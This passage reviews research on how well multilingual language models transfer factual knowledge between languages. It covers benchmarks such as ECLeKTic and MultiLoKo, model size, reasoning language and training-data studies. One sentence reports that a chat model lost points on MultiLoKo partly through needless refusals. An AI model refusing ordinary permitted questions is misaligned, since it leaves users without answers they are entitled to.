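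In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) taught models new facts to avoid uncertainty about what the models had already seen. They collected 80 films, songs and sports events from January to August 2025, at least six months after the models' training text ended, and discarded any that a model could already describe. GPT-4o-mini wrote multiple-choice questions from a document about each one, such as a question about the final score of a baseball game between the Los Angeles Dodgers and the Toronto Blue Jays. It also translated the documents and questions so that all were available in English, Japanese, Mandarin, French and Spanish. The researchers then continued a model's training on the documents in one language and asked the questions in the others.

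Larger models did better in every family tested, but the gains varied by subject and shrank as size increased. Size made a clear difference for films and sport, whereas transfer on music was already high in small models and stayed about the same in large ones.

Guessing probably explains part of this pattern. Each question has four options, so a model that has learned nothing will be right about a quarter of the time. One music question asks for the recurring theme in the lyrics of Alex Warren's "Ordinary" and offers "love and longing" as an option, which someone who had never heard the song might well pick, but nobody can guess a baseball score that way. For sport, the published averages imply that Qwen 2.5 7B got only about 38% of the questions right even in the language it had just studied. Over half of those correct answers could have been lucky guesses, and a lucky guess in one language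 doesn't make the model more likely to be right in another. If a larger model learns more of the game scores, a smaller share of its correct answers will be lucky guesses, so its transfer score will rise even if it is no better at transfer.

The test format also strongly affects the scores. Qwen 2.5 7B's average transfer score was 75% on Guo and colleagues' test but 23.5% on ECLeKTic, which uses the same formula. Picking an answer from four options is easier than producing it, and the model had read the document five times shortly before Guo and colleagues' test. Their scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence of how much of its older knowledge a model can express in another language.

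### The gap between the best and worst language

Another test of convergence is whether accuracy evens out across languages. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters the same 3,300 four-choice quiz questions in six European languages. The questions come from a French quiz site and cover 110 topics, many from everyday life and popular culture. The table compares the smaller and larger models in the nine families that have both. "Gap" is the difference in percentage points between a model's best and worst language.

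| Family | Sizes (billion parameters) | Average accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 8 → 32 | 56 → 64 | 7 → 8 |
| Apertus | 8 → 70 | 56 → 62 | 4 → 7 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 → 27 | 55 → 61 | 9 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 | 47 → 60 | 8 → 8 |
| EuroLLM | 9 → 22 | 44 → 50 | 5 → 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 → 27 | 41 → 47 | 4 → 5 |
| Granite 4.1 | 8 → 30 | 40 → 46 | 8 → 10 |
| OLMo 3 | 7 → 32 | 33 → 38 | 6 → 12 |
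| Gaperon | 8 → 24 | 42 → 41 | 11 → 9 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the nine families, but the gap narrowed in only two. Each model's accuracy in a language has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so most of these changes in the gap are too small to mean much. Still, the table shows that, at least for these questions, having a few times more parameters doesn't reliably even out accuracy across languages.

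A model that knows nothing scores about 25% in every language, so it has no gap between languages. OLMo 3 7B scored close to that, at 32%, in four of the six languages. The larger model in the same family, from a slightly later release, learned more, mostly in English, which widened the gap. The wider gaps are therefore not evidence that larger models keep their languages further apart.

Mosolova and Seddah also report that, on average, a model answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. They take this as a sign that access to facts depends on the language, but guessing alone could produce a figure this high. A model that knew 30% of the answers in all six languages and guessed at random on the rest would be about 48% accurate, which is what the 30 models averaged. It would get a mixture of right and wrong answers on 82% of the questions it guessed,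 or 57% of all questions. It would therefore look less consistent than the real models, even though it has one set of facts.

Real models don't guess at random. They tend to prefer the same plausible option in several languages, which produces fewer mixed results than random guessing would. Some of the 52% may therefore be facts that are available in only some languages, but the figure can't show how many. Better evidence of a language effect is that individual models are reliably stronger in some languages than in others. Gaperon 8B, built for French and English, scored 49% in French and 38% in Spanish, a gap that random guessing would not produce.

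All six languages use the Latin script and have plenty of text. Goldman and colleagues found much better transfer between languages that share a script, so this test leaves out the pairs on which models have the most room to improve.

### Steadier answers in any language

Some disagreement between languages arises because models are sensitive to wording, even within one language. A model that gives different answers to "Who produced this film?" and "Name the film's producer" will also give different answers in English and Japanese. If larger models are more consistent in general, their answers will also agree more across languages.

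Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, measured this steadiness in models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters. They took 1,000 factual questions and had other language models reword each one several times in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. Their coherence score is the average similarity, according to LaBSE, of a model's answers to questions with the same meaning. These are their main results, from one of the three rewording models:

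| Family | Sizes (billion parameters) | Accuracy (%) | Coherence, English only | Coherence, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 3.8 → 14 | 26 → 27 | 48 → 54 | 42 → 47 |
| Apertus | 8 → 70 | 22 → 32 | 53 → 57 | 45 → 52 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 → 120 | 29 → 30 | 45 → 55 | 41 → 50 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 → 14 → 80 → 235 | 32 → 29 → 35 → 41 | 49 → 48 → 57 → 55 | 43 → 44 → 49 → 46 |

The larger Phi and GPT-OSS models are much more consistent across languages than the smaller ones, but hardly more accurate. This helps separate agreement from accuracy, since the two rise together in most other studies.

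Coherence in English alone also rose about as much as overall coherence. Campese and Lauriola do not define the overall score precisely, but its generally lower values suggest that it includes comparisons between languages. If it does, greater sharing between languages should have made it rise faster than the English score, but only Apertus shows this clearly. So at least part of the extra agreement in larger models seems to be the same consistency that makes a model more reliable within one language.

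Qwen 3 is the exception, since its coherence fell between 80 and 235 billion parameters even as accuracy rose. The fall is smaller but still present when Campese and Lauriola use all three rewording models. They suggest that the largest model varies its wording more, which lowers the similarity of its answers even if they mean the same thing. The two models may also be a poor test of the effect of size. The 80-billion one is presumably Qwen3-Next, a later release with a different design. Both models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (about 3 billion in Qwen3-Next and 22 billion in the largest model), so parameter count is a rather loose measure of their size.

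Across all 11 models, the correlation between size and overall coherence was only 0.42. Apertus 8B, for example, had higher overall coherence than Qwen 3 14B.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure. The share of facts that Gemma 3 answered correctly in both languages rose from 35% to 64% between its smallest and largest model, but higher accuracy alone would have raised it to 60% if agreement beyond accuracy had stayed at 0.35. Accuracy also accounts for about nine-tenths of the rise in Llama and Qwen. The same answers therefore show a large effect of size when measured by the share right in both languages, but a modest one after correcting for accuracy. Goldman and colleagues' two scores differ in the same way.

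Sharing could contribute more than a tenth because, as in Diskind and colleagues' test, any right answers that a model gains by transferring facts between languages count towards accuracy.

The range of model sizes explains why Liu and colleagues sound more optimistic than Goldman and colleagues. All 12 models Liu and colleagues tested have 13 billion parameters or fewer, the range where the transfer score in ECLeKTic also climbed fastest. Even within their study, the gains slow down. Agreement beyond accuracy rose by 0.08 from Llama's 1-billion-parameter model to its 3-billion model, and by 0.02 from there to the 8-billion model. Mosolova and Seddah's smallest models have 7 billion parameters, so their study would have missed most of the early improvement. The kind of fact also matters, because models have to transfer ECLeKTic's facts from a single language, which is probably not the case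 for many of KLAR's.

BLOOM and Gemma 3 both cover a roughly twelvefold range of model sizes, so size range can't explain the contrast between them. Training text is the likelier cause. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, a small fraction of the amount used for any Gemma 3 model, and its official training languages include fewer than half of those in the test. OLMo 2 was trained on far more text than BLOOM, but little of it was in languages other than English, and its agreement beyond accuracy stayed flat over a thirteenfold increase in model size. The families that improved most by this measure were trained on plenty of text in many languages.

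Comparisons between models of similar size suggest the same thing. LLaMA-7b, which Qi and colleagues tested alongside BLOOM, had about four times as much training text as BLOOM-7.1b and scored 0.285 on RankC, compared with 0.263 for BLOOM-7.1b. That difference is nearly as large as BLOOM's gain from 1.1 billion to 7.1 billion parameters. On ECLeKTic, the transfer score was 17% for OLMo 2 7B, 24% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 40% for Gemma 2 9B. The gaps between these families were up to three times the gain from the last fivefold increase in Qwen 2.5's size. Families differ in design as well as training text, so these comparisons don't prove that text is responsible, but they show that parameter count is a poor guide to how well a model carries facts across languages.

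None of these studies fits a scaling curve, a formula that predicts agreement from the number of parameters and the amount of text. Three sizes per family are too few to tell a slow rise from a ceiling. Telling them apart would require training models of many sizes on the same text, with some facts appearing in only one language, and comparing transfer on the facts that every model learned. For now, the claim that transfer levels off near 14 billion parameters depends on one family and 384 questions.

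## How far do the strongest models and longer reasoning close the gap?

The strongest commercial models answer far more of ECLeKTic's questions than small open models do, but they still fail to carry some facts from one language to another. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) reports ECLeKTic results for 20 models. Gemini 3 Flash, the faster and cheaper member of Google's Gemini 3 family, came first, answering 68.5% of the questions correctly in their source language and 60.5% in the other languages. Its transfer score was 78%, so it failed to carry over more than a fifth of the facts it got right.

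In early 2025, the highest overall success scores Goldman and colleagues found were 41.6% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 38.8% for GPT-4o, with transfer scores of 65% and 67%. Piratla and colleagues later measured overall success of 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 29.0% for GPT-5 mini. The averages that Bajpai and colleagues published imply overall success of about 53% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Recent progress looks slight in that comparison partly because the studies used different prompts and judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an overall success of 40% in one study and about 34% in the other. Measured the same way, Google's Flash models went from about 34% to 53% in one generation. Bajpai and colleagues also didn't test Gemini 3 Pro or any of OpenAI's proprietary models, so the best score available at the time may have been higher.

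### More facts or better transfer?

A rising transfer score doesn't necessarily mean a model has become better at transfer, because chance lowers the score of a model that is unsure of its facts. If a model were equally reliable in every language, but its chance of answering correctly varied evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, its transfer score would be only 67%. If it learned the same facts more firmly, its score would approach 100%.

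Bajpai and colleagues designed the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score to correct for this. They ask each question ten times in each language. If s is the share of correct attempts in the source language, and t is the average share in the other languages, the two scores are:

Transfer score = sum of (s × t) ÷ sum of s

HAT score = sum of (s × t) ÷ sum of s²

When t equals s on every question, the HAT score is 100%, however many facts the model knows. (In practice it would come out slightly lower, because ten attempts measure s imprecisely.) A score of 80% means that if the model always answers a question correctly in the source language, it should be right on about 80% of attempts in the others. These are some of the results on ECLeKTic, with the source-language column calculated from the published averages:

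| Model | Right in source language (%) | Right in other languages (%) | Transfer score (%) | HAT score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 65.7 | 52.3 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 42.7 | 29.4 | 44.9 | 60.4 |
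| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1 | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |

The transfer score rose by 12 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, but the HAT score rose by only 3, which is within the margin of error. The newer model stores more facts and recalls them more reliably, but it loses about as much knowledge when the language changes as a similarly reliable older model would.

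Bajpai and colleagues' conclusion that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled may be too strong. The median HAT score was 75% for models whose training text runs to January 2025 or later, and 65% for older ones. But the older models are all open, while the newer group includes all the Gemini and Claude models, so the difference could reflect the kind of model more than its date.

Progress on reasoning tasks has been much clearer. Gemini 3 Flash answered 99.3% of the non-English questions correctly on the corrected version of MGSM, the mathematics test in which Peter and colleagues had found translation errors. Its English score was only 0.4 points higher. Some newer models may have seen these questions in training. The strongest models have nearly closed the gap on school mathematics problems, which contain everything needed to solve them, but they still have a substantial gap on ECLeKTic questions,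 which require them to recall a fact.

### Local knowledge in 31 languages

ECLeKTic covers only 12 languages, all with a fair amount of text. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) covers 31, including Khmer, Bengali and Tagalog. Its questions are based on popular Wikipedia pages in each language, excluding subjects that are well known worldwide. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language, and two other people checked the answers. Human translators then put all the non-English questions into English. The main results use the 250 public questions per language.

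The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%. The open model Llama 3.1 405B scored 34.3% and GPT-4o 34.0%. The difference between a model's best and worst language was 35 points for Gemini, 39 for Llama and 49 for GPT-4o, much larger than on tests with fewer languages.

These differences partly reflect the questions, because each language has its own set. Tagalog was the second-easiest language on average, which Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute to simpler questions. The English translations help to separate the difficulty of the questions from the models' command of the language. Bengali's questions ranked 26th easiest when asked in Bengali but 4th easiest when asked in English, so the main problem was probably the models' command of Bengali.

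For most languages, however, the models did worse on the same questions in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B each lost about 6 points, and GPT-4o lost about 3. English is usually these models' best language, so the loss suggests they had learned local facts in a form they could not fully use in English. Of the questions that Gemini or Llama 405B answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, they answered only 46% correctly in both.

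For Llama 3.1 70B, which has about a sixth of the parameters, that overlap was 45%. Average accuracy rose from 26.9% for the 70B model to 34.3% for the larger one, and higher accuracy alone would normally increase the overlap. So there is no sign that the larger model shares more between English and the local language. If anything, it lost more of its local knowledge in English, 6 points compared with 3 for the 70B model.

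### Why flagship results say little about size

Gemini 3 Flash may differ from Gemini 2.5 Flash in parameter count, amount of training text, design, and post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are more closely matched because OpenAI released them together. Size presumably explains much of their 22-point difference in overall success, though OpenAI may have trained them differently.

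Models with public parameter counts can score alike despite very different sizes. Gemma 4 31B answers about as many ECLeKTic questions correctly in the source language as GPT-OSS 120B, which has four times as many parameters.

Post-training can also lower a score without removing any facts. The chat version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 27.7% on MultiLoKo, compared with 34.3% for the base version, which was trained only to predict text. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute part of the difference to needless refusals and to replies in the wrong format, which are marked wrong because only exact matches count. The base version was also given five solved examples before each question, while the chat version was given none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English replies were so hard to process automatically that it scored below 5% in English, and Hupkes and Bogoychev left it out of the comparison between languages.

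Gemini 3 Flash's lead is unlikely to come from training on ECLeKTic's answers, which went online in early 2025, because the model's documented training text ends in January 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training text runs to January 2026, scored lower.

### More computation for each answer

Many current models generate intermediate text, which developers call thinking or reasoning, before they give a final answer. This uses more computing power per question but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Comparing the same model's answers with and without reasoning is therefore cleaner than comparing two flagship models.

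Reasoning helps most when the question is not in the source language. Turning thinking on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 8 points in the source language and 15 in other languages, which cut the cross-lingual gap from 13 points to 6. Gemini 3 Flash gained 3 points in the source language and 8 in other languages when it went from its minimal to its low reasoning setting.

Going from the low setting to the default, which allows more thinking, made almost no further difference. Accuracy in the other languages rose from 60.2% to 60.5%, and the gap narrowed from 9 points to 8. A little reasoning therefore seems to produce most of the improvement possible from this kind of reasoning.

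The HAT scores suggest that reasoning also matters in comparisons between models. All five results above 80% on ECLeKTic come from models that reason before answering. These models include the two GPT-OSS models, which get far fewer of the facts right than Claude Opus 4.7 does. The Claude models may have been at a disadvantage, because Bajpai and colleagues left thinking at each developer's default. Claude Haiku 4.5, at least, probably answered with little or no reasoning, since it got only 54% of the non-English mathematics problems right. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 56% with thinking off and 98% with thinking on.

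Both Gemini models generated 15 to 20% more thinking text on ECLeKTic when the question was not in its source language. Around 96% of that text was in English, whatever the language of the question. Bajpai and colleagues did not see the models first translate whole questions into English, which would have been an obvious explanation for the benefit.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found that five large open models also reason almost entirely in English. Accuracy was still 12 to 13 points lower when the source and target languages used different scripts, after adjusting for the models' general command of each language. This suggests that the language of the reasoning is not the only obstacle. The model still has to connect the name in the question to the fact it learned, and reasoning in English may not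 be the best way to do that.

### Which language should a model reason in?

Diskind and colleagues tested this by telling models which language to reason in, or letting them choose. They used ECLeKTic for local facts and CLIKE for widely documented ones, which appear in Wikipedia in every language used to ask about them. The instructions were always in the language of the question. For example, a Japanese question came with a Japanese instruction to translate it into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back.

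Reasoning in the question's own language raised accuracy by about 7 points on the widely documented facts and 6 on the local ones. Reasoning in English raised it by 12 and 9 points. The largest gains from a single attempt, 16 and 15 points, came from asking the model to consider where the fact originated and then reason in a language of its choice.

The table gives the percentage of ECLeKTic questions answered correctly in each language. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

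| Language of the question | Direct answer | Reasoning in the same language | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in a chosen language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 47.4 | 50.3 | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| English | 44.5 | 49.2 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Italian | 42.7 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 56.0 |
| French | 41.4 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 54.4 |
| Portuguese | 41.1 | 43.0 | 48.2 | 55.5 |
| Indonesian | 40.6 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
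| Spanish | 39.6 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Chinese | 36.7 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 55.5 |
| Japanese | 35.4 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 50.3 |
| Hebrew | 32.0 | 42.7 | 47.7 | 49.7 |
| Korean | 29.9 | 34.4 | 42.4 | 45.8 |
| Hindi | 29.7 | 38.8 | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| Average | 38.4 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 53.1 |

For direct answers, the best and worst languages are 18 points apart. When the model chooses its reasoning language, the difference falls to 11 points, and every language improves. Reasoning in English brings the languages slightly closer together, to within 9 points, but at a lower level. (English questions show no gain in that column, presumably because the researchers reused the direct answers.)

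The gap between English and Japanese narrowed more on the widely documented facts. Accuracy on direct answers was 66.5% in English and 39.3% in Japanese, a difference of 27 points. With a chosen reasoning language, accuracy was 75.5% and 66.8%, a difference of 9 points. Japanese Wikipedia also covers these facts, so many of the original failures were evidently not due to missing Japanese text.

Results on English questions help test why letting the model choose its reasoning language works. The model did better on them when it could choose (56.2%) than when it reasoned in English (49.2%), although English has the most training text. One ECLeKTic question asks where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied law. Asked in Italian and told to reason in English, a model named the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible guess for an Argentine lawyer. Given the choice, it reasoned in Spanish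 and correctly named the National University of La Plata. Diskind and colleagues selected this example because English had failed, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

Choosing the language and thinking about a fact's origin help models in partly separate ways. On local facts, models averaged about 50% when they chose the language freely without first considering the origin, 51.0% when they were told the source language, and 53.1% when they worked out the origin themselves. On widely documented facts, considering the origin made no difference.

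Telling a model which language a fact came from helps even without a reasoning step. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash this information, its overall success rate rose from 34.5% to 41.4%. A general hint to use knowledge from other languages raised the rate by less than a percentage point. The model reached 94.3% when given the relevant article in the source language, so it could usually understand the question and express the answer. When it failed without the article, it usually lacked access to the fact.

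These gains may be smaller in today's reasoning models. Diskind and colleagues switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in thinking, and the direct answers in their comparison involve no reasoning. A model that already reasons in English probably gets much of the improvement shown in the English column. It might still gain from switching to the language in which it learned the fact, since the built-in reasoning that Bajpai and colleagues measured is almost always in English.

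Reasoning in a freely chosen language also raised agreement between languages, from 49.8% for direct answers to 70.8%, 4.3 points higher than the improvement in accuracy would predict. Reasoning in the question's language raised agreement only to 58.5%, 1.7 points higher than predicted.

### Finding the answer and choosing it

A single attempt still misses many correct answers that the model can produce with more attempts. Diskind and colleagues had the model choose a reasoning language and answer each question 13 times. On ECLeKTic, at least one attempt was correct for 81.7% of the questions, but the model's final answer was correct for only 59.3%. On the widely documented facts, the two figures were 85.7% and 75.0%.

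Part of the 22-point difference on local facts comes from lucky guesses rather than knowledge the model failed to use. Diskind and colleagues acknowledge that 13 attempts give the model 13 chances to guess, which inflates the higher figure. When all 13 attempts were in the question's own language, at least one was correct for 71.6% of the questions, so changing languages added about 10 points. Changing languages also added 9 points to the accuracy of the final answers, which was 50.6% when all the reasoning stayed in the question's language. A single attempt in a chosen language did better than that 50.6%, reaching 53.1% with far less computation.

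Choosing between answers is hard because the correct answer to a question about a local fact may appear in only a few languages, while the model makes the same plausible mistake in the others. In another experiment, the model reasoned once in each of a fixed set of languages. A majority vote scored 53.4% on ECLeKTic, and a method designed to let a well-supported minority answer win scored 54.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Reasoning in several languages within one attempt didn't help either. In 99% of those attempts, the model kept the answer it had reached in the first language.

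## Does the uneven amount of text per language keep facts apart?

Most models learn from far more text in English than in any other language, which may explain why their answers differ between languages. A model may learn a fact in English first, because it comes up more often there, and in other languages as training continues. If so, the disagreement comes from too little text, and scale should eventually remove it.

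Testing this requires a model whose developer has released both its training text and copies saved during training. One of the few is OLMo.

### From 8 billion to 1.7 trillion tokens

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. They tested about 120 saved copies of the model on 1,197 of the KLAR facts in 12 languages. The number of parameters stayed the same, so only the amount of training varied.

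English accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps (209 billion tokens) and barely rose after that. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off at only 18 to 20%, typically before 2,000 steps (roughly 8 billion tokens). Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens, mostly English, made little difference to accuracy in those three languages.

French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish kept improving, but Greek levelled off early. Script therefore seems to matter more than ancestry, since Turkish is unrelated to English but uses the Latin script, while Greek is distantly related to English and has its own script.

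Consistency with English, which Liu and colleagues measured with the Jaccard index, followed the same curves. Facts that the model got right in Arabic were nearly always right in English too, so the index depended almost entirely on Arabic accuracy. With about 18% of facts right in Arabic and 80% in English, the index could not exceed about 0.22.

This is fairly strong evidence that other languages don't simply catch up in a model trained mainly on English. It is weaker evidence about families such as Gemma 3, which are trained on plenty of text in many languages.

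### How well does frequency predict recall?

For each fact, Liu and colleagues counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer, such as the Chinese names for France and Paris. Each tenfold increase in this count raised the chance of a correct answer by about the same amount. The correlation between the logarithm of the count and the share of correct answers was 0.93 at the end of training.

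That figure presumably describes averages over groups of facts, because individual facts were much harder to predict. The researchers chose a cutoff for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact at or above it. The table compares the best such rule with always predicting the more common outcome. It leaves out facts whose names are spelled the same in two of the languages, since one language's documents would count for the other.

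| Language | Facts recalled (%) | Frequency rule correct (%) | Constant prediction correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.7 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| French | 60.4 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Spanish | 53.3 | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| Turkish | 37.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Russian | 31.0 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| Chinese | 26.3 | 74.6 | 73.7 |
| Japanese | 18.4 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| Arabic | 17.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

In Arabic, the frequency rule is right 82.5% of the time, but predicting failure for every fact is just as accurate. The rule correctly identifies only one of the 210 facts that the model recalled. Spanish is the only language in which frequency adds as much as 5 points.

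Frequency still matters. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents, but few facts appear nearly that often. Only 21 of the 1,084 Russian facts in the comparison appeared in at least 201 documents, whereas 896 of the 914 English ones appeared in at least 108. Much of the overall correlation therefore probably reflects the difference between English and the other languages.

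### Facts that came from English

If a fact is rare in Arabic text and the model still recalls it in Arabic, it may have learned the fact in English. Liu and colleagues think this explains most of the correct answers below the cutoff. They also found that, among equally rare facts below the cutoff, the model processed a question more like its English version when it answered correctly.

However, the amount of transfer is hard to judge from these answers. The cutoff for a "rare" fact in Arabic was 3,485 documents, so the label covers every Arabic fact but one, and some of those facts may appear in hundreds of Arabic documents. The correct answers also cluster in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. Those two relations account for 337 of the 1,197 questions, and a model can often guess a continent. In Arabic, the model almost never recalled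 a place of birth, which is much harder to guess.

In languages written in Latin script, apparent transfer covered a wider range of relations, including citizenship. This is plausible, since the Catalan "Bulgària" and the Turkish "Bulgaristan" both resemble the English "Bulgaria".

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested transfer more directly by removing facts from the training text. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. If the model could then identify a fact in Persian, it had most likely learned that fact in English.

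A large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer. Each question offered five possible answers, and the wrong ones were chosen to be plausible, such as other major Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. Transfer looked much better when the wrong answers were chosen at random, which adds to the suspicion that guessing accounts for some of OLMo's apparent transfer.

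Facts about globally famous subjects transferred best. Facts about Persian subjects, which are far rarer in English text, transferred at close to chance level, although those that appeared often in English transferred moderately well. So a fact needs to appear often in the language the model learns it from, and even then it often doesn't transfer. The model was small and learned its two languages mostly one after the other, so larger models trained on both at once may transfer more.

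### When languages write about different things

Two languages can have the same amount of text and still differ in what that text is about. Suppose a model early in training is completing a Greek sentence about where Eleni was born. It has not learned anything about her yet, but Greek text mentions Athens more often than Madrid, so Athens is a better guess. Sorting text by language therefore improves the model's predictions before it has learned individual facts. mBERT tends to name Italy in Italian and Germany in German, which looks like the same kind of guess.

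Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* that this early sorting leads models to store facts separately when the language of a text is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer. To test this, they trained small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on two invented languages.

The training sentences gave the years and cities in which made-up people were born and died. Each of the two languages had its own sentence patterns, built from random words, but people, cities and years had the same spelling in both. The researchers varied the share of facts that appeared in both languages from 0 to 30%. They tested the facts that appeared in only one language with new sentence patterns from that language and with patterns from the other language.

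Accuracy in the original language stayed above 99%. In the other language, it ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities.

Inside the models, the researchers compared representations, the lists of numbers a model computes just before it predicts an answer. Their unification score is an average over facts:

Unification score = similarity of the fact's representations across languages ÷ similarity within one language

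A score near 1 means the model represents the fact in much the same way in both languages. The score correlated with accuracy in the other language at 0.97. Its value early in training indicated which models would transfer well at the end.

To test whether uneven content causes the separation, Blum and colleagues started with an equal split between the languages and added the same number of new facts in two ways. One version evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages. The other added the new facts to whichever language already mentioned that city or year more. Transfer was consistently worse in the second version. Since both versions added the same number of facts, the difference must come from how they were distributed.

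Making the languages harder to tell apart also helped. Models that read single characters transferred more when both languages used lowercase letters than when one used capitals. Using more sentence patterns per language also improved transfer substantially.

Scale did not help in this setting. Using ten times as many facts or training for ten times as long brought no improvement. Models with a tenth or ten times the usual number of parameters behaved much the same.

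The result for parameters may not hold for much larger models. The largest model tested had only about 20 million parameters, and in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, agreement between languages beyond what accuracy explains does rise with size. The result for data is more worrying, because if the mix of subjects stays the same, adding more text leaves a text's language just as useful a clue to its subject.

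Blum and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Languages that shared more tokens with English tended to be more consistent with it (average correlation 0.69). But token overlap explained almost none of the variation when the source language was Japanese or Chinese, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### An equal split doesn't solve the problem

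Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models on equal amounts of English and Arabic. Into the text they mixed documents about 2,048 invented facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact came up about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions and fitted this equation to the results:

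Accuracy in English = a + b × English exposures + c × Arabic exposures

The ratio c ÷ b measures how much an Arabic exposure helps the model answer an English question, relative to an English exposure. A ratio of 100% means the two help equally, and 0% means the Arabic exposure doesn't help.

Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters, so about 110 exposures in the other language were worth one in the language of the question. In a model nearly 20 times as large, with 7 billion parameters and correspondingly more training text, the ratio rose only to 5.9%, or about 17 exposures for one.

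English and Arabic differ in grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, any of which might explain the result. So the researchers also trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each word had an unrelated set of tokens in each copy. The ratio was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one, which amounts to no sharing. It rose to 83% when matching tokens shared half of their embeddings (the numbers that represent a token inside the model), but only to 9% when they shared a fifth.

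Facts can therefore stay apart even when languages have equal amounts of text. An uneven split may even help. Piratla and colleagues cite an earlier small experiment in which performance in two languages was comparable only if one had more text than the other.

These ratios look much worse than Gemini 3 Flash's transfer score of 78% on ECLeKTic, but they probably exaggerate the problem for commercial models, which are trained on far more text, much of it covering the same facts in several languages. Gaber and colleagues allowed no ordinary document to appear in both English and Arabic. In the experiments by Blum and colleagues, facts stated in both languages were among the biggest aids to transfer. Names were also spelled the same in both invented languages, which may be why even the weakest of those models transferred 40% of the facts.

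### What the ATLAS scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted such formulas to 774 runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The main one is:

Loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

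N is the number of parameters and D is the effective amount of text in the language of interest. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited scale, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula allows for transfer by counting other languages towards D. For Hindi, it would be:

D = Hindi tokens + τ₁ × tokens in language 1 + τ₂ × tokens in language 2 + τ₃ × tokens in language 3 + τ₀ × all other tokens

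Each τ is a transfer weight. If English had a weight of 0.1, a billion English tokens would help with Hindi as much as 100 million Hindi tokens. The three languages with their own weights are those that most often accompanied Hindi in the training runs. With these separate weights, the formula explained 82% of the variation in new language mixes, up from 66%. The full version also discounts repeated text, which matters for languages such as Hindi and Swahili, where new text runs out.

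A second formula covers what happens as developers add languages:

Loss = E + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^(−0.04) ÷ T^β

K is the number of languages and T is the number of tokens in each. The positive exponent means that languages compete for parameters. The negative exponent means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because it benefits from the others.

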